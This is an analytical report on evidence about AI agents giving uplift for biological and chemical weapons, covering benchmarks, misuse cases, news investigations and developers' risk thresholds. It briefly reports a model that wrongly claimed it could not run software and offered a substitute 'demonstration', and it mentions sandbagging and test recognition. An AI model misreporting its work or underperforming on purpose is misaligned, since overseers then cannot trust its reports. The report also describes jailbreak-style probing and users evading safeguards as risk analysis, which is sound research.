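Every model that produced a score beat the median biologist. Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the averages. Four of the eight models refused all or nearly all attempts at the dual-use problem, so the range of scores on that problem comes from the other four. The lower scores there fit their conclusion that agents apply established methods at expert level but are weaker when they have to devise something new.

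#### How good were the experts?

The biologists' scores on the design task varied widely. The three weakest models averaged 70% to 75% but beat only seven of the 12 biologists, so the other five must have scored about as well as those models or better. Since all 12 biologists averaged 33%, the remaining seven must have scored close to zero.

That pattern suggests that some people cleared a hurdle that others didn't, most likely programming. A biologist would normally do the design work with a dedicated program or by hand, but the test required code. Liu and colleagues found coding errors in several submissions, even though they had asked for biologists with two years of experience. They also think the biologists would have done better with feedback between tasks. The comparison therefore shows that agents are better than many biologists at biology problems posed as programming problems, but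 it is weaker evidence about who understands the biology better.

When an agent writes the code, its user doesn't need programming skills, which even trained biologists often lack. But ABC-Bench had no novice participants, with or without AI, so it cannot measure how much AI helps novices. Its results may therefore matter less for the novice threat model than they seem to.

#### Progress and its limits

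Models' scores have risen quickly. On a 2025 version of *ABC-Bench*, the best model averaged 53% across the three tasks and the biologists averaged 24%. On the 2026 version, the best model to attempt all three averaged about 91%, while the biologists' average was almost unchanged at 25%. Some of the models' gain may come from changes to the test, because Liu and colleagues kept refining the instructions to get the best performance from the models.

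Several scores on two of the three tasks are now 100%, so those tasks, like many written tests, can no longer show improvement in the strongest models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that harder benchmark tasks still distinguish between the models, and that recent gains are concentrated in those tasks. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends benchmark tests partly because they can rule capabilities out, but they can't do this once models score 100%.

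The scores also can't simply be multiplied together to estimate the chance of completing a whole chain of tasks, because they include partial credit. An average of 75% could mean that three in four attempts succeeded completely, or that every attempt missed a quarter of the requirements and none would have worked.

#### From the computer to the bench

Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory, using a model that OpenAI released in 2025. A human assistant gave the model the locations of the materials and photographs of the equipment, then tried to run the instructions it wrote. When an error message appeared, the assistant passed it on word for word, and the model consistently corrected the fault at the first attempt. All three runs joined pieces of harmless DNA as intended.

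Surprisingly, the model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suggest that it did not always check its work thoroughly in the simulator available to it. In the laboratory, the assistant kept reporting errors back to the model until none remained. The model could evidently fix these mistakes once they were pointed out, but it did not reliably look for them itself. This supports the view that checking and retrying can keep a chain of tasks from failing.

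The demonstration was small. A procedure that worked only 40% of the time would have about a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding three times in a row. People prepared the materials and confirmed the result. The model corrected only errors in code, so the runs did not test whether it could diagnose an experiment that went wrong for biological reasons.

#### What "end to end" means here

SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a plain-language account of the benchmark, concludes that AI is widening access to certain technical steps while "stopping short of automating the pathway end-to-end, at least for now". The results support that limit on what agents have been shown to do, but they are weaker evidence of what agents cannot do, because the benchmark could not have shown full automation even if it were possible. Agents began each task with materials that the researchers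 supplied, rather than with their own output from an earlier task, so an early mistake could not affect later tasks.

SecureBio says the three tasks are a small part of what an attacker would need, and that many technical and logistical barriers fall outside the test. It also says the findings do not show that AI has definitively lowered the threshold for developing a biological weapon. Liu and colleagues want future tests to cover more steps, so that the combined results could support an estimate for a whole sequence. Such an estimate would still need evidence on how success at one step affects the next.

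### Choosing and running biological software

Biologists use specialised programs to predict how molecules behave or to design new molecules, and most of these programs are hard to operate without training. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) tested whether agents could take over some of this work. The study assumes a user with a background in the life sciences but no experience with such software, who therefore knows more than a complete amateur.

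#### Picking the right program

In one part of the assessment, seven agents with web access answered 61 questions about which program suits a given purpose. They answered each question twice, once with a list of 53 options and once without. On the 32 plain questions about what programs do, many agents scored around 80%. The other 29 questions described a project with a biological aim, and the agents had to identify the program it needed. Every agent did worse on these, with many scores between about 30% and 70%.

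Refusals explain some of the drop, because the projects involved some risk. But models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse. The two sets contained different questions, so it is unclear exactly how much of the difference comes from the added context. The drop is still informative, because a novice would rely on the agent mostly for the harder task of judging what a project needs.

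#### Running it

In the other part, the agents had to use two programs for simplified tasks. One task was to reproduce a published calculation after the researchers removed the results from the files. The other was to work through the basic steps of redesigning a protein. Lee and colleagues graded whether the agents followed a sound procedure and handled the data properly. They did no laboratory work and did not judge whether any design would function.

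The agents generally chose reasonable strategies, and success rates on the first task were high for many models. But few agents were perfectly consistent, and a single mistake often ruined an attempt that had been going well. Some took all their data from one source when the task required two. One model tended to conclude wrongly that its computer could not run the program, and produced what it called a demonstration instead. A user who didn't know the software might mistake the demonstration for the real result.

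Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of biological detail in their instructions to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail helped on some tasks but not on others. In one case the agents did worse with more detail, perhaps because it drew their attention to one data source and away from another they also needed. Even someone with deep biological knowledge may therefore struggle to predict what an agent needs to be told. An expert's advantage over a novice could be smaller than expected here, but neither could be sure of instructing the agent well.

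#### What the assessment leaves open

Lee and colleagues think their results may understate the risk, because each agent received one set of instructions and then worked alone. A person who stayed involved could correct small mistakes, and many of the failed attempts were only one mistake away from success. It is uncertain how much this would help a novice, who would have to spot the mistake before correcting it. Like ABC-Bench, the assessment cannot measure uplift, because it included no human participants for comparison.

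Other features of the design made the tasks easier. The researchers had already downloaded the programs and installed the supporting software, which can be a substantial job. They also tested each program separately, whereas real projects often use several in turn. Lee and colleagues draw no conclusion about such sequences. They add that the agents may have recognised the tasks as tests, with unknown effects on their behaviour.

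An earlier report, RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), covers eight agents on tasks that lie between computer design and laboratory work. Performance varied, but every model produced biologically coherent designs in some attempts. Such occasional success is useful mainly to people who can tell the good attempts from the bad.

Agents may be able to modify biological software as well as run it. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report a 2026 case study in which an AI engineer without biology training used a coding agent to adapt a biological model. They judge that the actual risk of misuse is most likely low.

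#### The industry's forecast

The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief cites RAND's assessment of the seven agents to support the concern that agents reduce the expertise people need. It also says that agents may be able "in the near future" to coordinate several advanced biological tools across whole sequences of work, including planning experiments, interpreting data and improving on earlier results. Laboratories that customers can operate remotely could reduce the need for expertise further.

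The brief also suggests that agents could make a threat easier to carry out by managing tasks and adapting plans, even if the underlying science stayed as hard as before. For this it cites RAND's 2024 planning exercise, which tested language models, not agents, and found no significant benefit. The suggestion is plausible but thinly supported. It comes from the AI companies' own association, after conversations with experts, and should be treated as an informed forecast.

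The Frontier Model Forum usefully recommends that evaluators test agents and biological tools together, because the combination may have abilities that neither shows alone. Existing tests fall well short of this. Drawing on their own experience of testing agents, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* that how evaluators design, run and score a test strongly affects what its results imply about risk. The two main studies show this. Posing biology problems as programming tasks favoured the agents over the experts in ABC-Bench, while RAND's ban on follow-up instructions probably limited its agents' performance.

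### The evidence at each stage

Planning has the most public tests. They show that agents can find and combine information, write detailed protocols and often choose suitable software. Current tools could therefore automate many separate planning tasks, but the evidence that they could produce a complete, workable plan is much weaker. The five protocols that Claude Mythos Preview wrote as an agent averaged four critical failures each, and RAND's agents did worse when a question described a whole project. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the results may understate what the newest agents can do.

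Public tests also cover some parts of production. In ABC-Bench and the automated laboratories, agents successfully directed real equipment, using harmless materials and with professionals on hand to prepare the work and deal with problems. This is good evidence that current tools can automate some laboratory tasks under those conditions, but weak evidence about production as a whole. The beginners in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* worked by hand and mostly used AI to answer questions. None of these tests measures what a novice could do in a laboratory with an agent.

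Evaluators have published little on acquisition. Some computer tasks in ABC-Bench and RAND's work relate to this stage, but only as isolated technical exercises, so they do not show whether current tools could automate it.

Neither ABC-Bench nor RAND's assessment of the seven agents covers release, so their scores provide no evidence about whether agents could automate that stage.

Evaluators hold back material partly because a detailed test could help the people it is meant to guard against. Liu and colleagues did not publish the instructions for their dual-use problem, and they acknowledge that even reporting on such abilities can draw attention to those abilities. Lee and colleagues withheld their full list of programs and some of the agents' designs to avoid spreading information someone could use to cause harm. They also kept their questions private so the test would stay valid for future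 models. So little has been published on acquisition and release that outsiders cannot tell whether evaluators have tested agents on these stages and withheld the results, or have not tested them at all.

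## What has been seen in real use

Even the most realistic tests of agents involve people who don't want to hurt anyone. Evidence about people who might want to comes from AI companies, which can see what happens on their own services, from journalists with inside sources, and from police and prosecutors. None of the cases described here involves a novice who used AI agents to make a chemical or biological weapon, but they can help show who turns to AI for weapons-related work and what it does for them.

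### Anthropic's biological cases

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from fraud to conventional weapons, and five concern biology. Anthropic knows of no other private company that has published evidence of possible misuse of its services for biological weapons development.

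The people in the five biological cases were working scientists, most of them with links to state institutions or state funding. They got around restrictions that block access to Anthropic's models in their regions. They used Claude to plan studies, analyse data, and write grant applications and progress reports. The research was dual use, meaning its results could serve medicine as well as weapons. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

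These scientists are very unlike the attacker in the novice threat model. They had long training and institutional support, and some probably had access to specialised laboratories. Their cases are therefore more relevant to the expert threat that CB-2 describes. "Misuse" also covers more than weapons work. In two of the five cases, Anthropic said it banned the accounts because the users had evaded its regional restrictions.

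Claude's help varied a lot across the five cases. In one, safeguards limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In another, Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. That saved a lot of skilled desk work, but the application only proposed the experiments, so the drafting speed is little evidence about the experiments themselves. None of the cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes.

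Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. The count can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users seek dangerous help, because the search covered only activity associated with these institutions. Anthropic sees the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers regularly evade its controls to use Claude for dual-use work, but not as evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude is making worse.

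Anthropic argues that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, because skilled people can describe dangerous work as legitimate research. Some may believe that description themselves. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If Anthropic is right, novices should be easier to notice than experts, because they would find it harder to present a believable project. The idea is plausible, but it can't be tested on the five cases because none of them involves a novice.

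### An agent as purchasing clerk

Evaluators have published little about whether agents can help with acquisition, but another of Anthropic's cases provides a little evidence. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to help buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The goods were conventional, not materials for chemical or biological weapons.

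The manager combined Claude with agents that operated a web browser. The system collected prices for roughly 40 items per tender, merged spreadsheets and copied the results into the manager's purchase-tracking software. Claude also searched for suppliers in several countries and drafted correspondence with them. According to Anthropic, this fully automated a workflow that would have taken a clerk a lot of manual work.

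The case is good evidence that current agents can do the clerical work of buying and can chain tasks, using the output of one in the next. But the user was a professional who knew the trade, had an employer and customers, and could recognise a bad quotation or a badly drafted document. A novice would have none of these advantages. Dangerous biological and chemical materials are also subject to legal and physical controls that efficient paperwork does not remove, and the case does not show how well an agent could deal with them.

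Anthropic found this activity hard to identify because each request seemed "individually mundane". A company that wants price quotes and tender documents looks like any other business. The purpose was much clearer from briefings the manager wrote with Claude's help, which explicitly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. An investigator has to look at an account's activity as a whole to recognise such a case, and it helps if the user has written down the aim.

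### Are cyberattacks a preview?

Anthropic's boldest claim is about computer crime, where it says in a heading that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It says that a lone activist, several financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against many victims, and that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In one intrusion, AI agents did nearly all the work and collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

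If AI had done the same for biological weapons, most of the novice threat model would already be confirmed, but the attackers in these cases were not clearly beginners. One was a suspected state hacker, and several were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group already known for large data thefts. The cases are stronger evidence that AI lets a few people do the work of many than that it makes up for a lack of skill. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse".

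The company measures uplift more loosely here than in a trial. Its investigators use their own judgement to estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an attack. They have no control group of similar criminals without AI, because nobody could run such an experiment.

Even if the claim is right about cyberattacks, it is weak evidence about physical ones. An agent can carry out a software attack itself because the target is another computer, whereas laboratory work still needs a person or a robot. Working malicious software can also be copied with almost no effort, while anyone making a physical weapon has to repeat the work for each batch and can fail each time.

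The number of tries matters even more. A criminal who attacks 1,000 companies with a 1% chance of success at each can expect ten successes, and the failures do the criminal little harm. Someone who has the same chance of completing a physical plot, but the means to try only once, will almost certainly fail. Physical attempts also use up materials and can injure the attacker or alert the police, whereas many computer criminals work from a different country than their victims. Computer crime also attracts far more people than mass murder does because it is profitable.

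One of Anthropic's conventional weapons cases involved both kinds of work. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. They ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group already had hardware and relevant expertise. A test firing apparently failed, and within hours they were asking Claude why. One failed test is weak evidence, since experienced engineers have them too. Still, the agents had helped the group make substantial progress on the software, which did not guarantee that the rocket would work.

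The comparison with cybercrime works better for the parts of a weapons plot that happen on a computer, such as research, planning and correspondence, where the same agents could save a novice the same kind of effort. Cyberattacks also show that agents can carry out long sequences of steps outside tests, against real organisations that are trying to stop them. This supports the claim about chaining, but only for work in which the agent can see the result of each step.

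### The Wall Street Journal's investigation

Anthropic's cases involve various kinds of professionals. More relevant to ordinary users is a Wall Street Journal investigation of 25 July 2026, which reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, notes that the Journal strongly implied that these were real users, not testers, but did not fully explain how the requests were detected.

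The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some of the users received step-by-step guides that employees said even high school biology students could follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some "deadly accurate". OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) adds that no US federal law required the company to notify them.

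The Journal also reported that in summer 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, the company flagged the model internally as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives reportedly also told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI may have lowered the rating because of new test results, better safeguards or a wish for fewer restrictions. The order of events makes it reasonable to ask whether commercial pressure played a part, but it does not show which reason was decisive.

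OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. It said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them for safety before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It also said it refers such requests to the police when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. This implies that OpenAI judged that none of the suspended users' requests met that standard. Nobody outside the company can check that judgement.

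OpenAI's point about poisons affects how to interpret "hundreds", because someone who wants to poison a relative is dangerous but is planning a different crime from someone who wants to kill thousands. The total also doesn't separate people with a plan from those who were writing a novel, testing the chatbot or curious, but it leaves out any users who weren't detected.

The expert reviews show that the model could give accurate answers, but not that the people who asked could have used them. In the Active Site trial, leading models from that same summer gave beginners no significant advantage in finishing their laboratory work. Experts may find an answer alarmingly good partly because they know how to use it. However, the trial covered demanding virology, so it offers little reassurance about poisons.

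### What police and prosecutors have said

Court records are one of the best places to look for evidence that AI made a decisive difference to a plot. The records that mention chatbots mostly show that a suspect used one, and officials rarely say what would have happened without it.

#### The toxin plot in India

The case closest to the threat model is an alleged plot to use a biological toxin. In November 2025, anti-terrorism police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* (2025) quotes an official as saying that the doctor had started making the toxin but had not finished. Investigators did not yet know how pure the material was or how the men intended to use it.

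By May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency had charged the three men over a conspiracy to poison people in public places, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026). The agency said foreign handlers linked to Islamic State had guided them. In August, a court refused the doctor bail because, it reasoned, a professional doctor must have known how dangerous the toxin was, the Gujarati newspaper Gujarat Samachar reported. None of these three accounts mentions a chatbot.

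The claim that the doctor used an AI chatbot comes from a separate source, an assessment by the private company Indago Technologies, cited in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026). According to the assessment, the doctor used ordinary search engines and at least one public AI chatbot for research. This does not establish that the chatbot supplied anything the search engines had not.

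Even if the claim is right, the main suspect was not a typical novice. He had a medical degree, alleged accomplices and a handler abroad. The police say they caught him through a confidential tip-off, which suggests older methods of detection still work when a plotter has used AI. Alexe also cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving the same toxin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties.

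#### Explosives, poisoning and firearms

Officials have said more about chatbots in cases involving other weapons. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) summarises charges over the deadly car explosion near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. Investigators allege that one of the accused, whom they call his group's in-house engineer, used ChatGPT to research explosive rockets. But the attack was a car bombing, so the alleged rocket research does not suggest that ChatGPT made it possible.

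In October 2025, police in North Carolina charged a woman with the attempted murder of her husband. NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025) reports that investigators believe she researched lethal drugs with ChatGPT and other online tools. The Independent, which draws on an officer's affidavit, reports that it is unclear which drugs were used. Without knowing that, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT's answers played any part. The case fits OpenAI's statement that most of the worrying requests it found were about poisons.

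The strongest official claim concerns a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT a year later. He said that if a person had been on the other end of the screen, "we would be charging them with murder" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His statement was an accusation made at a news conference, not a court finding. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime. The court file contains more than 200 AI messages, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). A shooting also requires far less technical skill than a biological weapon, so advice or encouragement could matter even if it taught the attacker nothing new.

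### How far observed use can be trusted

Companies and police see only some of the misuse. A company can monitor its own service but not a model that someone runs on a private computer, and police can investigate only the cases they learn about. If 12 cases are found, the true total could be 15 with very good detection or 120 with poor detection. A rising count may mean that more people are trying, or that investigators are getting better at finding them.

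For the same reason, the absence of a known novice plot is only moderately reassuring. Suppose the authorities detect and publicize one plot in five. If five novices had used agents in serious attempts, the chance that none became public would be about one in three. If 20 had tried, it would be about 1%. The lack of known cases is therefore evidence against a large wave of attempts, provided that detection is at least that good, but it does not rule out a handful. An attack that caused mass casualties would be much harder to miss.

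Studies of extremists can also miss private uses of AI. Alexe describes research by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists online, on more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content that circulated in terrorist and extremist spaces. The organisation's monitoring indicates that extremists use generative AI primarily for propaganda and for manipulating content. But propaganda is meant to be seen, and a collection of shared material would be unlikely to include someone's private conversation with a chatbot about a weapon.

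#### Who is asking, and why

A company may not be able to tell what a user intends, even after reading the whole conversation. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, describes a test in which federal investigators posed as ordinary users and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electricity grid. Such a test could look like a real plot to the companies, at least at first. CybersecAsia likewise reports that it is unclear whether similar requests to other companies came from people who meant harm or from people testing the systems.

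Dangerous users are also so rare that most alarms will be false. A chatbot might have 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a serious crime. If its monitoring system catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, it will flag about 10,000 harmless people, and fewer than one in 100 flagged users will be dangerous. Human reviewers can improve on that by reading the conversations, but they will still have to guess in many cases. This uncertainty is a reason not to treat hundreds of disturbing requests as hundreds of plots, and also to worry about relying on a company's private decision that none of them needed to be reported to the police.

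#### Who decides what becomes public

These accounts aren't necessarily false, but they are a poor sample of how people use AI because every source is selective. Anthropic chose its most striking cases, and publishing them shows its vigilance and supports its argument that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities. The Journal's inside sources may have remembered the worst conversations best. Prosecutors present the facts that support a charge.

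Companies also have reasons to stay silent, including bad publicity, users' privacy and the risk of teaching others the same methods. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the authorities within seven days, according to CybersecAsia. Officials would then depend less on what companies volunteer, though the public might still learn little.

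#### Use is not uplift

A plotter can consult a chatbot at every stage and learn nothing that a library would not have provided. Pearl makes this point about a New York Times report that members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, had asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for an attack. If the report is true, the advice may have helped, but a good book on motorcycles would probably have helped too. The same doubt applies to tests that produce frightening transcripts. According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, experts told the New York Times that a major biological attack remains unlikely, although AI could lower the barrier for people with scientific training or malicious intent.

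To show that AI made a difference to a real plot, investigators would need to establish what the suspect could already do, which of the AI's answers they acted on, and whether they could have found the same help elsewhere. A chat history can provide some evidence on the second point, and a search history might help with the third. No public account of these cases covers all three points. Until one does, the cases can confirm that people with harmful aims consult AI, but estimates of any advantage it gives them have to come from trials and expert judgement.

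## How developers and forecasters judge the risk

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone knows how much it would help a real attacker. Laboratory trials take too long to inform that decision, so companies rely on quick tests and the opinions of a few specialists. They also need a rule for what to do when this evidence is inconclusive. Until 2025 the rule hardly mattered, because developers thought it was clear how much their models would help an attacker.

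### How the answer stopped being "no"

In 2024, Meta tested whether its Llama 3 models helped people plan chemical or biological attacks. It found no significant uplift for either type of attack, whether participants had some formal training or none. OpenAI judged the same year that its o1 models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. Both conclusions were easy to defend because the models were weak.

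By April 2025, OpenAI was warning that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic acted first, activating a package of stronger safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) when it released Claude Opus 4 that May. Its policy reserved these safeguards for models that could significantly help novices make and use weapons.

Anthropic describes the decision as precautionary. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had this ability, but better test results meant it could "no longer confidently rule out" such help, though it had been able to for every earlier model. The uplift in its planning trial had come close to the company's limit, and specialists who probed the model found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but not all. Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard, tested the model and judged its own compliance,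 arguing in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that the new protections met the standard.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in the biological and chemical category, though it acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent* card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August it did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to the *GPT-5* card.

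Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Barak said that in 2024 models may have only repeated what a search would find, but that this was no longer true. He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological threats than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on how scarce knowledge and laboratory skills are. He said an agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap. He could not say for sure that it would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

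Barak says security depends on gaps in both knowledge and laboratory skills, but he claims only that the agent narrows the gap in knowledge. The Active Site trial tested laboratory skills that same summer and found that AI had no significant effect on how many beginners finished.

Google used a more graduated system, with an "early warning alert threshold" that comes before the critical level. This let Google respond without deciding that a model had become dangerous. In August 2025, The Decoder reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached the early warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

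### What "cannot rule it out" means

Suppose a company would consider a model dangerous if it tripled novices' success. The company runs a trial and estimates that the model doubles their success, with a 95% confidence interval from no effect to a quadrupling. This result shows neither that the model is dangerous nor that it is safe. Two companies could agree on all of this evidence and still make different decisions. One that waits for proof of danger would release the model as it is, while one that wants proof of safety would add safeguards first.

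Which rule makes sense depends on what each mistake would cost. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, including the harmless biology questions that the model would refuse to answer. Let L be the expected loss from releasing the model without them if it really has the capability. If the safeguards work perfectly, they are worth having whenever the probability p that the model has the capability is high enough:

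p > C / L

If L is 50 times C, the safeguards are worth having once p exceeds 2%. If they prevent only half the harm, p must exceed 4%. A company can therefore reasonably apply safeguards even if it believes that a model probably lacks the capability.

The public easily misses this distinction. The headline on Nolan's article says ChatGPT Agent "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development", but the OpenAI employees quoted in the article say they do not know whether the agent could do this for a novice. A "High" rating given on these grounds means that OpenAI considered the chance that it could too large to ignore, but doesn't show how large OpenAI thought that chance was.

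Once leading models pass nearly all the written tests, a company must either run a slow trial with human participants or assume the model is dangerous. The 2025 decisions were therefore partly due to a shortage of hard tests.

### The judgements of 2026

Anthropic's language became firmer during 2026. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, says the company's February policy puts less weight on a simple yes or no at each threshold.

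*CB Threat Models*, from the same set of notes, describes the CB-1 threshold as "likely crossed" by the same model, because it could give specific information that saved even experts a lot of time.

In June, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and it used the same verb for Claude Opus 5. In September, it went further and wrote of Claude Mythos 5.1, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities." But it thought, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 offered limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

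The public evidence about novices changed less than the wording did. No one has yet reported results from a laboratory trial with beginners for any of these models. A commentary on the September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, explains how a rating can carry over without such a trial. If Mythos 5.1 is at least as capable as Mythos 5, it automatically gets the same CB-1 rating. The commentary assumes it is, even though some of the biology reviewers disagreed that the newer model was more capable. Carrying a rating forward is cautious and saves time, but any mistake in the first judgement also carries over to every later model.

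#### A threshold that moved

Anthropic is less sure about CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It decided that Mythos 5 did not meet it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This description is close to the wording of CB-2 that Anthropic had replaced a month earlier, although the older wording also required weapons far more damaging than COVID-19.

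According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic describes its change to the CB-2 threshold as a clarification, not a substantive revision. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists it as an "updated threshold". The new definition may well measure danger better, but outsiders have reason to be wary when a company rewrites a threshold just as its models approach it.

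In November, Anthropic again decided against CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, it calls the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but finds "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only loosely relevant. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page nevertheless warns that the model's abilities in areas such as biology are advanced enough to be misused to create dangerous weapons. Anthropic therefore sells the same underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026): Fable, which has strong biology safeguards and is open to anyone, and Mythos, which organisations have to apply to use.

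#### OpenAI and Google

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI (2026) rated "Critical", its highest level, for cybersecurity or any other category. The company rates each category separately, so the cybersecurity rating does not measure whether the model could replace a biologist.

Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that Google had not placed any model at its critical level by July 2026, and that it would not launch a model that was reaching that level without appropriate protections. Google's models had improved a great deal since the alert of August 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI had placed several of their models above their own thresholds for novices.

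Different definitions could explain part of the gap. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* assesses whether a model could give attackers meaningful uplift "leading to additional expected harm at a severe scale". Expected harm depends partly on how many people would attempt an attack, which CB-1 leaves out. A model could therefore reach CB-1 but not Google's level, even if both companies had the same evidence.

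Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against the critical levels and includes independent external testing. It also covers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and whether it underperformed on purpose. Both matter for ruling out a danger, because a model that hides an ability looks the same in testing as one that lacks it.

Other developers have made no comparable judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed more than ten biological and chemical evaluations by Anthropic for Claude Opus 4, and none for DeepSeek's R1. Because DeepSeek had published no tests, the lack of an official warning about R1 was not evidence that it was the safer model.

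### Criticism of the decisions

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed developers' biological tests after the release of Opus 4. It concluded that the tests reveal little about whether an amateur could develop a weapon, but it considered Anthropic's ASL-3 decision largely justified. These conclusions are consistent if the developer must show that a model is safe, because weak tests cannot show that. Epoch AI also found it unclear where Anthropic's limits for acceptable uplift came from.

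In its September 2026 review, MCNAIR agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2 but raised a different problem. In one automated design task, Anthropic limited the model to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. The tokens cost about $50, while the human participants had up to three hours of well-paid expert time. MCNAIR estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard tasks with a larger budget, so the result may understate what a determined user could get from Mythos 5.1.

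MCNAIR was also concerned that Anthropic had apparently added no new automated test for CB-2 since late May. Experts need a lot of time to judge long plans by hand, and the reviewers doubted that manual review could keep up as models improve and companies have less time to test them. They wanted an outside assessor to see all the unpublished data behind a decision and then publish a conclusion, and cited SecureBio's work on one of Anthropic's risk reports as an example.

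Mowshowitz calls the decisions "a function of vibes". He writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement without a stated rule. He thinks most of the decisions are good, but wants the company to say what score would have triggered CB-2. Fixing a number in advance would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But the number is useful only if it is well reasoned, and Anthropic's five-times threshold of 2025 was impossible to reach.

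gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that a single threshold biases decisions towards "not crossed", because a company needs strong evidence to declare that a model has reached it. Intermediate warning levels would let weaker evidence trigger some precautions. Google's alert threshold already works roughly like this. The article also notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds with Mythos 5, despite deciding that the model had reached only one. This weakens the objection in practice, since the missing label did not mean missing safeguards.

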